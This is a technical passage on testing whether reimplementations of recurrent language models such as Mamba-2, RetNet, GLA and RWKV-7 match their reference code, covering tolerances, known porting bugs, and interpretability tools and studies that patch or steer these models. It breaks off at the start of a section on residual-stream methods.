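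Two community ports publish small tests of this kind. fkodom's *yet-another-retnet* runs a two-layer RetNet on 16 random tokens and checks that the parallel, recurrent and chunkwise outputs agree to about 0.00001. EasyDeL, a JAX library, checks that its GLA layer gives the same output with and without chunks of eight tokens, also to 0.00001. EasyDeL's test starts from a random state, so a program that ignored the starting state would fail. But the test draws the decays from a sigmoid of random numbers and omits GLA's sixteenth root, so on average a contribution shrinks to about 0.2% of its size over one chunk, compared with 67% with the root. The test therefore checks the transfer between chunks well, but not long memory.

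Neither test compares the port with the reference code, so a port can pass both and still be wrong. If a GLA port had its temperature in the wrong place, all of its forms, including the full pass, would contain the same mistake and agree with each other.

### Using the same tokens for both programs

Free generation is a poor way to locate a mistake, because the logits stop being comparable after the first differing token. The mistake may also have occurred long before that token but been too small to change any earlier one.

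The alternative is to feed both programs the same fixed text and compare their logits at every position. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. A text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 comparisons, and the tester can plot the largest logit error against position. The shape of the curve narrows down the cause:

| Where the error appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| At every position, including the first | A projection, a normalisation or the logits layer |
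| From the second token | The decay, the convolution or the token shift |
| From the first token of the second chunk | The state passed between chunks |
| Only in single steps after a prefill | The stored state or buffer, or the decode code |
| Gradually, over hundreds of tokens | A slightly wrong decay, or a state in low precision |

The last test, free generation, is still necessary because some mistakes are in the generation loop, such as feeding back the wrong token or failing to advance a position counter. Both programs decode greedily from the same prompt. The tester records the position of the first differing token and, at that position, the gap between the reference's two highest logits and the largest logit error. The logits are still comparable there because both programs have processed the same tokens up to that point.

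Suppose the outputs first differ at token 312, where the gap between the top two logits is 0.0003 and the two implementations' logits differ by up to 0.0002. The gap is less than twice the logit difference, so rounding could explain the mismatch under the margin rule. If the gap were 0.8, some logit would have to be off by at least 0.4, which in float32 is almost certainly a mistake.

### The JAX port of Mamba-2

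Santoni and Thapar's March 2026 port of Mamba-2 to JAX is a well-documented example. JAX is a Python library whose compiler, XLA, translates the same code for CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. The official code depends on fused kernels for NVIDIA GPUs, while the port has no hand-written kernels. The port is now part of Bonsai, a public collection of JAX models.

The port loads the five official checkpoints, which range from 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. On all five, Santoni and Thapar report a perplexity within 0.0005 of the official code's. The perplexities printed for the 780-million-parameter model differ by 0.0006, which is consistent with rounding. At a perplexity of 10, a difference of 0.0005 means that the log-probability of a token differs by 0.00005 on average. A wrong decay or a missing term would almost certainly produce a larger difference, but larger errors at individual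 tokens could still cancel in the average.

The comparison of individual numbers covers only the 130-million-parameter model and one input of 512 tokens. Both programs ran in float32 on the same type of GPU, with TF32 off, and the reference was version 2.2.2 of the official package. The last hidden state, from which the model computes the logits, agreed to within 0.0001, and the first 256 logits to within 0.0002. The test also allowed a relative error of 0.00001. If the two allowances add up, as in the usual comparison functions, a logit of 20 could differ by 0.0004 and still pass.

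An input of 512 tokens fills exactly two chunks of 256, so the test checks one transfer between chunks but not a partly filled chunk.

Santoni and Thapar compared the port's decoding with its own full pass and found a largest logit error of 0.00013. This is about the same size as the tolerance for the comparison with the official code, so there is no sign that the port differs from the official code much more than its decoding differs from its full pass. If both tests used the same model and input, the port's decode logits were within roughly 0.0003 to 0.0006 of the official full pass, at least for the logits both tests covered.

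They give four rules for precision:

- Keep the running sum to which each layer adds its output in float32.
- Store the decay parameters as logarithms in float32, and exponentiate them only when needed.
- Convert the input of each normalisation to float32 before computing the variance, then convert back.
- Use the highest available precision for matrix multiplication while testing.

The first three belong in the finished program, while the last is a condition of the test. Santoni and Thapar warn that breaking any of them causes errors to build up through the layers without visible failure.

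To measure the effect of the decay's precision separately, they ran the 130-million-parameter model in bfloat16 on a TPU with a 1,024-token prompt and compared two versions that differed only in the precision of the exponential. The logits differed by at most 0.013, which is 65 times the absolute tolerance in the float32 test. One reason is that a decay of 0.999 rounds to 1 in bfloat16, so a contribution that should halve in about 700 tokens never fades.

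Santoni and Thapar conclude that correctness requires float32 here, because the error is large enough to affect sampling. That is plausible for a port that keeps its logits in float32. But in a program that outputs bfloat16 logits, the final rounding can add a larger error than the decay does.

In another experiment, they replaced the operation that hides later tokens with an equivalent row-by-row loop. The outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model remained bitwise identical, even in bfloat16, though prefill slowed from 42,631 to 7,330 tokens per second. Bitwise agreement is thus a realistic goal when a researcher reorganises a program without changing its arithmetic, and any difference is a reason to look for a mistake.

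### What 64 matching tokens prove

The first version of the paper, by Santoni alone, also reports that greedy decoding matched the official code for 64 steps. Neither the abstract nor the body of the later version repeats this claim, which leaves that version without a test of token-exactness, though the omission doesn't mean the result was wrong. The first version has no perplexity measurements. Santoni argues there that identical tokens are strong evidence for identical perplexity, but this doesn't follow, because greedy tokens depend only on which logit is highest.

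How much would 64 matches show? Suppose that each token had the same independent probability p of differing. The probability of 64 matches in a row would be (1 − p)⁶⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest mismatch rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 0.046

A port that changed 4.6% of its tokens would still pass one time in 20, and one that changed 1% would pass about half the time. Ruling out a change rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 matching tokens, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000.

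Even these numbers are too generous, because tokens aren't independent. Many are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long name. Small models often repeat themselves under greedy decoding, and 64 tokens of a repeated sentence test few separate decisions. In a recurrent model, errors in the state also carry over from token to token. Most importantly, programming mistakes don't cause errors at random. If a port fails only when the text crosses a chunk boundary, a test that never reaches the boundary will pass every time.

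The logits can also have large errors even when every token matches. In Wu and Xu's transformer tests, 39 of 500 prompts had a gap below 0.25 between the top two logits. If the same share applied here, about five of the 64 tokens would have such a gap. A port with logit errors of up to 0.125, over 600 times the tolerance, would still get the other 59 right and might get all 64. Saving the logits during the same run would provide much stronger evidence with little extra work.

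### Choosing prompts

Counting prompts is safer than counting tokens, because tokens within one continuation depend on each other. If the reimplementation and the reference produce the same continuation, up to a fixed length, for each of 59 randomly chosen prompts, then the share of such prompts on which they would differ is below 5%, again at 95% confidence. With about 300 matching prompts, the limit falls to 1%. The result applies only to the kind of text the prompts came from, up to the tested length.

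This calculation needs a random sample, but a random sample is a slow way to find mistakes. A second, deliberately difficult set is better for that. It could include

- prompts of one token, and prompts that end just before, at and just after a chunk boundary;
- long texts whose continuation depends on something near the beginning, to exercise the slowest heads;
- code, tables and other languages, which may produce unusual gate values;
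- prompts on which the reference's two highest logits are close together.

Near-ties between the top two logits make the test more sensitive to small errors, but a changed token there may be only rounding. The tester has to compare the gap between the two logits with the logit error before calling the change a mistake. The estimated mismatch rate should exclude test cases chosen for their near-ties, since they would make the port look worse than it is on ordinary text.

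### Testing kernels against plain PyTorch

Flash Linear Attention's developers check fast kernels for many architectures against slow versions of the same operations. According to a reply in *Decay-Gated O(N) Causal Linear Attention with Fused Triton Kernel*, a Hugging Face forum thread, the library's contribution guide asks developers to start with the equation and write it in plain PyTorch before writing the chunkwise, parallel and recurrent kernels. They compare each kernel with the plain version before measuring its speed. The guide's sample tests include lengths such as 63, which don't divide evenly into blocks of 64.

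The guide also requires a comparison of gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Some interpretability methods use gradients to estimate which internal values matter, so a token-exact port with incorrect gradients can still give wrong results with those methods.

The forum reply reports similar tests of a kernel that another user had posted. The kernel added a whole block of 64 tokens to the state before computing any output in that block, so the outputs for early tokens could depend on later ones. Its results differed by up to 2.01 from a correct token-by-token calculation but matched a slow copy of the kernel's own steps to within 0.00000003, so a test against that copy alone would have missed the error.

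A simple test for this problem is to change only the last token's value and look at the earlier outputs, which should stay the same. In the posted kernel, they changed by up to 0.148. At a length of 65, the kernel also turned the zeros that filled up the last block into ones, which then entered the state. (The reply's author suspected that the posted file was an unfinished prototype.)

Comparing the kernel with a plain implementation of the equation catches mistakes in the kernel, but if both follow the same misreading of the equation, their outputs will still match. Only outputs from the original code or weights can reveal that error.

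### Faults in published code

The official Mamba-2 code had a bug in its decode step. *Mamba2's Forward–Step D-Parameter Divergence* (2026), a blog post about issues 887 and 888 in the project's tracker, describes the bug. The skip term D normally has one value per head, but an option gives it one per channel. With four heads of 64 channels, D then has 256 values. The full forward pass correctly arranged them in four rows of 64, but the step code treated them as the values of 256 separate heads.

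The post's description of this as a silent failure seems right for only one of the two code paths it shows. The other path multiplies a table with 256 rows by a table with four rows, and PyTorch would raise an error.

Comparing a full pass with single steps catches the fault only if the values of D differ. Before training, every D is 1, so it makes no difference which head gets which value. The suggested test fills D with random numbers and requires agreement to about 0.001. It should also randomise other parameters that start at 0 or 1, such as biases and normalisation scales. Trained weights usually vary, but a test with them covers only the options that the particular model uses. The fault also means that a port can match the official decode step and still be wrong.

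Hugging Face's Transformers library had a different Mamba-2 fault. According to the record of the fix, *Mamba2 generation mismatch between input_ids and inputs_embeds*, the model generated different output when given the prompt as embeddings (the vectors it looks up for each token) instead of token numbers. The fault was in how the code handled the stored state. Researchers use embeddings to alter the input in ways that no token allows, so the fault could have affected an experiment even though ordinary generation worked. Greedy decoding from the same prompt in both formats catches it.

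Padding can change a recurrent model's output when prompts of different lengths share a batch. A transformer can ignore the padding tokens, but a recurrent layer that processes them before the real text carries their effect forward in its state. The code for one Mamba-2 checkpoint, *modeling_mamba2.py*, therefore masks the padding and cites issue 66 in the official tracker. The test runs a short prompt alone and then in a batch with a longer one, and compares the logits of the short prompt's real tokens within a tolerance, because the batch size can change the rounding.

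Transformers also had a fault in Gated DeltaNet layers, which resemble those of RWKV-7. *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* records that the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next code used the stored state only when a single new token arrived. When several arrived together, the layer silently started from zero, as if there had been no prompt. A test comparing full prefill with single-token steps would have passed despite the fault. The developers added a test that processes the same next token alone and as the first of several. Before the fix, every number differed between the two. A third model, OLMo Hybrid, carried the matrix state forward correctly in this case but replaced the convolution buffer with zeros.

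syncdoth reports that the RetNet paper's equation for the chunkwise form omits the decay inside each chunk. The paper's pseudocode has the same omission, so Sun and colleagues may have corrected the equation in a later version and missed the pseudocode. The example in syncdoth's readme would expose the mistake, because it runs eight tokens through all three forms with a chunk size of four. syncdoth reports that the chunkwise results still differ slightly from the others after the decay is added, but doesn't give the size of the difference. Until someone measures it, the parallel form is the safer choice for prefill in that port.

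The public record for RWKV-7 is less detailed. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of flash-linear-attention* lists a fix in version 0.3.1 to how the library initialises RWKV-7 in bfloat16 on a CPU. Loading trained weights would normally overwrite the faulty values, so only a test with freshly initialised weights is likely to catch the error. The same release changed how RWKV-7 caches its token shift, so it is worth repeating the prefill-and-step test after an upgrade.

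No porting fault with a comparable public record is known for xLSTM. No published check seems to run all five architectures through the same tests either. *Flash Linear Attention* comes closest. The library includes RetNet, GLA, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, and its developers say they have verified the code on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. But a kernel can agree with the library's own plain version without the model being token-exact against its original code, so anyone who needs token-exactness for all five still has to run the comparisons separately.

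## Software that exposes the internal state

A port can pass all of these tests and still be hard to study if its recurrence runs inside a fused kernel. Mamba Lens, a PyTorch rewrite of the original Mamba (the predecessor of Mamba-2) for interpretability, makes it easy to see what goes missing. By default it has a hook point for every intermediate value. With an option called fast_ssm it calls the official Mamba kernel instead and loses the hooks for

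- the step size after the softplus;
- the decay, and the factor that scales each new input;
- the starting state and the state after every token;
- the output before the skip term.

The kernel's inputs and final output remain available. A similar option for the convolution removes the value between the convolution and SiLU, because that kernel computes both at once.

These values take up a lot of memory. In the 370-million-parameter model, each of the 48 layers has a state of 2,048 by 16 numbers, and together they take 6.3 megabytes per token in float32. Saving every state for a 1,000-token text would take 6.3 gigabytes, and the decays and input factors would each take as much again. A kernel can still save some of the states. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.mamba mixer* uses a training kernel that stores fewer intermediate values, but its prefill code copies intermediate states into buffers so that later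 prompts with the same beginning can reuse them.

### Implied attention weights

A transformer's attention layer computes a table of weights that specifies how much each token draws on each earlier one. Recurrent layers never build such a table, but their equations imply one. In the parallel form, the value vₛ contributes to the output yₜ with the weight

M(t,s) = L(t,s) (kₛ·qₜ),

where L(t,s) is the product of the decays since token s. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, add this view of Mamba to the two usual ones, the parallel scan and the recurrence.

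In Mamba-2 the step size Δ also matters. Take a head in which a step size of 1 halves the state, and three tokens with step sizes of 1, 3 and 1. The decays are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.5. The third token's weights follow in three steps:

1. Multiply the decays since each token. This gives 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625 for the first token, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the third.
2. Multiply by the dot products of the third query with the three keys. If these are 2, 1 and −0.5, the results are 0.125, 0.5 and −0.5.
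3. Multiply by each token's own step size, which gives 0.125, 1.5 and −0.5.

With values of 8, 2 and 6, the output before the skip term is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1. Unlike attention weights in a transformer, these weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

TransformerLens, a widely used Python library for interpretability, can compute this table for Mamba-2. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.ssm2_mixer module*, the function stops after step 2 by default, and an option adds step 3. The weights reproduce the layer's output only when step 3 is included. In the example, the default weights make the second and third tokens look equally important and would give an output of −1.

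candle-mi, the Rust rewrite of RWKV, changes the weights further. For RWKV-6, the source code on Docs.rs sets negative weights to zero and divides each row by its sum. Doing this to the example gives 0.08, 0.92 and 0, which looks like an ordinary attention pattern but would produce an output of 2.46. Such a table is useful for a picture, but a researcher who wants to know how much a token contributed needs the weights before normalisation.

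RWKV-7 has implied weights too, although its decay is a matrix. Expanding the recurrence gives

M(t,s) = k̃ₛᵀGₛ₊₁Gₛ₊₂…Gₜrₜ,

where each G is the matrix that decays the old state and removes a value from it. When s = t there are no matrices in the product, and the layer adds its bonus for the current token. In the earlier example, where a new value of 9 replaced the 5 stored under the key p, the token that wrote the 5 has a weight of exactly zero for the query p afterwards.

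In Mamba-2, the convolution has already mixed each value with the three before it, so a weight belongs to a position rather than to a single token. The table also grows with the square of the text's length. For a layer with 24 heads and a text of 2,000 tokens, it has 96 million entries and takes up 384 megabytes in float32. TransformerLens recommends the function only for texts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

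### Wrapping the original code

Older versions of TransformerLens rewrote each model in a common format, and support for new models lagged behind the field, according to the project. Version 3 introduced TransformerBridge, which loads the Hugging Face implementation and attaches hooks to it. Each architecture needs only an adapter that maps the names of its parts. TransformerLens now lists more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families, with experimental support for Mamba and Mamba-2.

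For Mamba-2, the hooks are on the input projection, the convolution, the inner normalisation and the output projection. The readme lists no hook between the convolution and the normalisation, where the recurrence happens. The wrapper passes the layer's input to Hugging Face's plain PyTorch function and hooks its output. The hooks therefore cannot read any state that the function computes internally, even though no fused kernel is involved.

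The developers describe the forward pass as "bit-for-bit HF equivalent" (HF is Hugging Face). This is the strongest of the four levels of agreement, and it is plausible because the wrapper and Hugging Face run the same code. The claim doesn't cover the official Mamba-2 package, and it may not hold for Hugging Face's own model when that uses fused kernels. The wrapper also inherits any faults in the code it wraps, such as Hugging Face's earlier mistake with prompts given as embeddings.

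The project has 81 integration tests for the two Mamba adapters. Its general benchmark, verify_models, skips both adapters because it relies on the hooks and weights of a transformer.

Hooks at module boundaries can also stop working partway through a run. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.depthwise_conv1d module* warns that the convolution hook fires during prefill but never during decode steps with a stored state, because the Hugging Face code then reads the convolution's weights directly instead of calling the module. A steering vector added at this hook would act on the prompt but silently stop acting during generation. The documentation suggests running the model token by token through its forward function, or computing the convolution by hand from the stored buffer.

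It is also unclear whether the value at this hook has already passed through SiLU. The documentation for the Mamba-2 layer implies that it has, but a hook on a PyTorch convolution would normally capture the value before SiLU. A researcher can check by looking at the smallest entry. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so a lower value means the program hasn't applied SiLU yet.

### Rewriting the forward pass

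Mamba Lens runs the recurrence as a PyTorch loop over the tokens and gives the state after each token its own hook, so hook_h.2 in a layer exposes the state after the third token. TransformerLens fixes its list of hooks when it builds the model, but the number of states depends on the prompt's length, so this required an addition to the hook system.

The documentation demonstrates activation patching with two prompts about Emma and Shelby that differ in who gives an apple away. The program replaces the state at one layer and one token with the state from the other prompt, and measures how far the answer moves from one name towards the other. It repeats this for every combination of layer and token, so a 20-token prompt takes 960 runs on a 48-layer model. The patch replaces only the matrix state, which is not all that the layer remembers. The layer's convolution still uses unpatched inputs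 for the next three tokens.

Mamba Lens splits two of the official weight matrices into separate parts. This is described as numerically equivalent, but multiplying by smaller matrices can change the rounding. The documentation describes no comparison with the official model. A researcher can make a partial comparison by running the same prompt with and without the fast options, which use the official kernels, and comparing the logits. This would test the recurrence and the convolution, but not the loading of the weights or the rest of the layer.

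candle-mi covers RWKV-6 and RWKV-7, along with transformers and a few other kinds of model. Its recurrent hooks are RwkvState, RwkvDecay and RwkvEffectiveAttn, the last of which gives the implied weights. A researcher can also multiply what chosen tokens write into the state by a constant. Zero is a knockout, meaning that the token writes nothing.

A knockout of this kind removes a token's contribution for all later tokens, while blocking one attention weight in a transformer removes it for just one. In RWKV-7, if the constant applies only to the new value, as its description suggests, the token still removes the old value. In the earlier example, knocking out the token that wrote 9 would leave nothing under p instead of restoring the 5.

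The RWKV-7 agreement test compares candle-mi with reference outputs from a Python script. According to its header in candle-mi 0.1.8, the script loads the published weights and runs its own PyTorch forward pass to avoid compatibility problems with the Flash Linear Attention kernels on Windows. It then saves the highest logits for a test prompt. The developers say they checked one detail, the activations in the low-rank gates, against the library's source code. The test can therefore miss a mistake in implementing the equations if both programs contain it.

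The three tools compare as follows:

| Tool | Recurrent models | Hooks inside the recurrence | Documented agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | Mamba, Mamba-2 | None listed | Bitwise with Hugging Face's code |
| Mamba Lens | Mamba | Step size, decay, state after each token | No test described |
| candle-mi | RWKV-6, RWKV-7 | State, decay, implied weights | Highest logits against the project's own PyTorch version |

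candle-mi's developers write that, to their knowledge, it is the only interpretability toolkit with hook points for recurrent architectures. As worded, this is wrong. Mamba is recurrent, and Mamba Lens has a hook for its state at every token. TransformerLens also has hooks for Mamba models, though outside the recurrence. A narrower claim may be right, since candle-mi is the only one of the three that documents hooks for RWKV. None of them documents hooks for RetNet, GLA or xLSTM, or for the state of Mamba-2 after each token.

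The tools' hook names aren't interchangeable either:

| Hook | Mamba Lens | TransformerLens, for Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| hook_in_proj | The values only | Gate, values, B, C and step size together |
| hook_conv | As many positions as the prompt | Three more positions than the prompt |
| hook_ssm_output / hook_ssm_out | Before the gate and the output matrix | The output of the whole layer |

### Recomputing the text at every token

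candle-mi doesn't store anything between generated tokens. Each time it adds a token, it runs the model on the whole text again. To generate 50 tokens after a 100-token prompt, an ordinary program processes 149 tokens, while candle-mi processes 6,225. Its developers accept this cost because the hooks can then act on the whole context at every step.

In a rhyming experiment, steering with recomputation reportedly produced two more successful couplets out of 15, compared with one more with a KV cache. The use of a KV cache implies that the model was a transformer. A difference of one couplet is too small to show much, and the runs also differed in when they applied the steering. The KV-cached version applied it once, during prefill, while candle-mi reapplied it at every step.

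Recomputation by itself shouldn't change the result, because in all the models discussed here, later tokens can't affect the values at earlier positions. If two programs make the same edits at the same positions, they get the same output up to rounding, whether they recompute the text or continue from a stored state. The output can differ if the programs edit different positions.

The one-channel head with a decay of 0.5 and keys equal to 1 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the prompt has three tokens and the model generates five more. The table gives the change in the state, assuming that the generated tokens stay the same:

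| Intervention | After token 3 | After token 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the stored state once, after token 3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Add 1 to the value of every token | 1.75 | 1.99 |
| From token 3 on, add 1 to each newest value and keep the state | 1 | 1.97 |
| From token 3 on, recompute the text with only the newest value edited | 1 | 1 |

An edit to the stored state fades at the rate of the layer's decay, while an edit to every token reaches a steady level. The last two rows use the same instruction, "edit the newest token", but recomputation discards the earlier edits. Researchers who describe a steering experiment on a recurrent model therefore have to report the edited positions and whether the program kept the edited state. Otherwise another researcher could repeat the experiment in a token-exact port and get a different result.

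### Does wrapping make rewriting unnecessary?

A wrapper runs the original code, so it avoids the problem of matching a reference when a study needs only the residual stream. The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output, and it passes between modules, where a wrapper can read and change it. Rewriting the model for such a study gains nothing and risks the porting errors described in the earlier sections.

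The argument is weaker for quantities inside the recurrence, although a researcher can recover some of them despite the missing hooks. A Mamba-2 kernel takes the values, keys, queries and step sizes as separate inputs, and the queries don't affect the state. If the researcher calls the kernel again with every query set to (1, 0, 0, …) and the skip term switched off, the output at each token is Sₜ(1, 0, 0, …), the first column of the state. With 128 key channels, 128 calls, each selecting a different column, return the full state after every token. Replacing the values instead recovers the implied weights. If the value is 1 at token s and 0 everywhere else, the output at token t is M(t,s), including the step size.

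This gives the states that the reference kernel implies, up to rounding, so it is also a good way to test a rewrite. But it can't change them. To do that, a researcher using the original code can stop after the chosen token, edit the stored state and continue, which is enough for a single patch. Intervening at every token requires decoding step by step, which loses the speed of the fused prefill kernel and may change the rounding. Changing the decay for one key channel of Mamba-2 requires different code, because the kernel accepts only one decay per head.

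Wrapping is therefore the better default for the residual stream and anything else that crosses a module boundary. Rewriting is worth the extra testing when the experiment has to change the recurrence itself. A wrapper could also replace just the recurrence with its own loop, but that loop would need the same tests as any other rewrite.

### Folding normalisation weights

A rewrite can also change internal values on purpose. HookedTransformer, the older TransformerLens class, by default folds the weights of each layer normalisation into the matrix that follows it. A normalisation layer first standardises its input to x̂, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The next matrix W, with bias b, computes

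W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W Diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b).

The right-hand side uses a new matrix and a new bias, and the normalisation no longer needs γ or β. For example, with x̂ = (1, −1), γ = (2, 0.5), W = (3, 4), and no shift or bias, the original multiplies (2, −0.5) by W and gets 6 − 2 = 4. The folded version multiplies (1, −1) by the new matrix (6, 2) and also gets 4. If a researcher adds 1 to the second entry of the matrix's input, the output rises by 4 in the original but only by 2 in the folded version.

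HookedTransformer also centres weights by default, which changes the residual stream. TransformerBridge leaves the Hugging Face weights unchanged, so its internal values match Hugging Face's and differ from HookedTransformer's. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode` restores the older behaviour. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, it also restores the older hook names, so a researcher who turns it on to make an old script run may also change the values it reads.

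In recurrent models, folding the normalisation's scale γ and bias β into the matrices that follow can introduce an error. RWKV-7 applies the token shift between the normalisation and the matrices, and its buffer of previous inputs starts at zero. From the second token onwards, both inputs to the shift contain β, so their mixture contains the full β and folding is exact. At the first token, the previous input is zero, so the mixture contains only (1 − μ)β, where μ is the mixing weight. The folded version would still add the full β, and the error would enter the state. Folding only γ avoids this.

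RetNet's score normalisation and the running maximum in mLSTM likewise change internal values with little or no effect on the output.

### What to compare once the tokens match

Which further comparisons a token-exact port needs depends on the values that the experiment reads or changes:

- *Residual stream*: compare it after every layer, with both programs using folded weights or both using the original ones.
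- *State*: compare it at several tokens, including some far into the text, after undoing known differences such as a transpose, a constant factor, RetNet's rotation or the scale of an mLSTM state. The convolution or token-shift buffers need their own comparison.
- *Decays*: compare these directly, because a small error in a slow decay may not affect the tokens until much later.
- *Implied weights*: use the same definition in both programs, with the step size included and before any normalisation.
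- *Effect of an intervention*: make the same edit in both programs and compare how much the logits change.

The last comparison reveals differences in scale that a researcher may have missed in the others, such as the doubled state in the first section. Patching a state from one prompt into another within the same program would not reveal these differences, because the copied state already has the right scale.

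## Interpretability studies of recurrent models and comparisons with transformers

Researchers have been patching, steering and probing recurrent models since at least 2024, and some of their results depend more than others on an exact implementation. A slightly inaccurate port may still show which layer carries information about a name through a sentence, but may not be accurate enough to show that Mamba responds more strongly to an intervention than a transformer does.

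### Where a computation happens

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether methods for finding circuits in transformers also work on Mamba. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task. The study used the 370-million-parameter Mamba model, Mamba Lens hooks, and prompts in which three friends go somewhere and two of them give something to the third. The task is to name the third friend, which the model does correctly about 96% of the time.

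One layer and one token at a time, they replaced internal values with those from a prompt in which one name was different. Layers 0 and 39 (of 48) mattered most. They then put the values from the changed prompt into every layer's convolution, so that no layer could pass the right names from token to token. They restored layers one by one until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every restored set, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them, so layer 0 seems to work mostly on each token separately.

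Layer 39's convolution moves each name one token forward before the recurrence stores it. To change the model's answer, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the recurrence's input for each name, then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. The new name then had a higher logit than the old one more than 95% of the time.

They describe no comparison between Mamba Lens and the official code, though one would help explain one of their observations. The convolution covers four tokens, but its weight for the oldest was always zero, which they attribute to a likely bug in Mamba's training code. A mistake in the rewritten convolution could have the same effect. Reading the weights in the published file would show whether the rewrite is at fault, because a porting mistake can't put zeros there. A misaligned convolution could also make names appear one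 token late, although a model with that fault would probably not answer 96% of the prompts correctly.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, question whether a search like this finds the only circuit. In Mamba-2, the step size Δ tends to be large at the start-of-text token and at line breaks, a pattern they call the state sink. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, they silenced 254 heads whose step size responds to the start-of-text token but not to other boundary tokens. On the first eight tokens of the text, this raised the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token) by 1.70 nats more than silencing 254 random heads did. A 1.70-nat increase divides the probability of the correct token by about 5.5.

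They then picked another 254 heads by a different rule, taking those with the highest step-size activations. The two sets share 13 heads, which is about as many as two random choices of 254 from the model's 5,120 heads would share. The table gives the rise in loss, compared with random sets of the same size:

| Silenced heads | Tokens after the start of the text | Line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text specialists (254) | 1.70 | 6.79 |
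| Highest activations (254) | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| The 13 heads in both sets | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the 13 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Highest activations without the 13 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

For line breaks, each set still has an effect without the shared heads, so neither is the only set that matters. The evidence is weaker for the start of the text, where the highest-activation set has no clear effect without the 13 shared heads. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, only the highest-activation set still has a positive effect without the shared heads. The line-break result may also depend on the text, because in a related test, silencing the specialists had an effect of 7.42 nats on Wikipedia articles but only 1.57 nats on a more mixed collection.

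Silencing a head can also change the outputs of the other heads. If a Mamba-2 layer normalises all its heads together after the gate, as burn_mamba does, silencing 4 of 80 heads with equally large outputs makes the remaining outputs 2.6% larger. Silencing random sets of heads controls for this only if their outputs are about as large as those of the selected heads.

The specialist heads matter beyond the first few tokens. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a 1,024-token text and asked the model for it at the end. The intact 2.7-billion-parameter model retrieved the fact in all 30 trials, but it failed every trial when the specialist heads were silenced. Silencing other heads with equally strong step-size activations did not change the success rate.

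For Mamba-2 they used their own modified PyTorch forward pass. They describe a reproducibility check, but no comparison with the official kernel.

### What the step size controls

Jiang and Zhang chose the heads by their step sizes, but changing those step sizes hardly affected the loss. In the two Mamba-2 models, setting the input-dependent part of the step size to zero or replacing the step size with its median changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Silencing the output of the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

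Jiang and Zhang found that setting the step size to zero had a large effect in Mamba-1, but they point out that this operation differs from the one they used in Mamba-2, although both are called `delta_zero`. In Mamba-1, they set the finished step size to zero, so the layer neither forgets nor writes, and if the intervention applies at every token, the state stays empty. In Mamba-2, they set only the projection to zero. The learned bias remains, so the head continues to write and forget at a fixed rate. The results therefore don't show that step sizes matter less in Mamba-2 than in Mamba-1, and a more exact port would not change that.

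In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found a task on which Mamba-2's step sizes determine the outcome. A common explanation for Mamba's poor retrieval is that a fixed-size state can't hold everything in a long text. To test this explanation, they put the name to look up before the phone book, so that the model needed to store only one number. They tested an 8-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA on 150 entries and Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral AI, on 400.

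Both models still did poorly on long phone books. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on the longest ones. Yarden and colleagues then copied the step sizes of the phone number's ten digits from the run with this marker into the run without it. This raised accuracy almost as much as adding the marker had, and copying in the other direction removed the marker's benefit. Multiplying the ten step sizes by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100%, or close to zero if the constant was small.

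Because the intervention increases the step size, it writes more of the phone number into the state and also erases more of what came before it. In a head with a decay rate of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the state keeps 90% of its content at each token, and the new input enters with a weight of 0.1. With a step size five times larger, the state keeps 61% and the input's weight is 0.5.

To find out why the unaided model doesn't do this, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read one property from a layer's internal values. With the marker, a probe could distinguish the right entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, the probe's accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and the step sizes took several more layers to reflect the difference. Copying step sizes helped most in the early and middle layers. Yarden and colleagues conclude that the information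 about relevance often arrives too late. The patching results support this better than the probes do, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. The success of scaling the right ten step sizes shows that step sizes are a sufficient means of control, but it doesn't explain why the unaided model fails, because choosing which ones to scale requires knowing the answer's position.

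The two studies don't contradict each other. Jiang and Zhang changed the step sizes of about 5% to 8% of the heads and measured the loss on boundary text, whereas Yarden and colleagues changed every head at ten tokens and measured retrieval.

NVIDIA published its model in the format of its own training software, so Yarden and colleagues had to convert the weights to the official Mamba library's format. The paper reports no test of the conversion. A mistake in converting the slowly decaying heads, for example, could lower retrieval accuracy and look like a weakness of the architecture. But Codestral Mamba showed similar trends, and the appendix mentions no conversion for it. Increasing ten step sizes would also be unlikely to bring a badly converted model to nearly perfect accuracy.

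### Reading and steering the residual stream and the state

The first comparisons with transformers used methods that work on the residual stream, which recurrent models also have. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three of these methods on Mamba and on versions 4 and 5 of RWKV.

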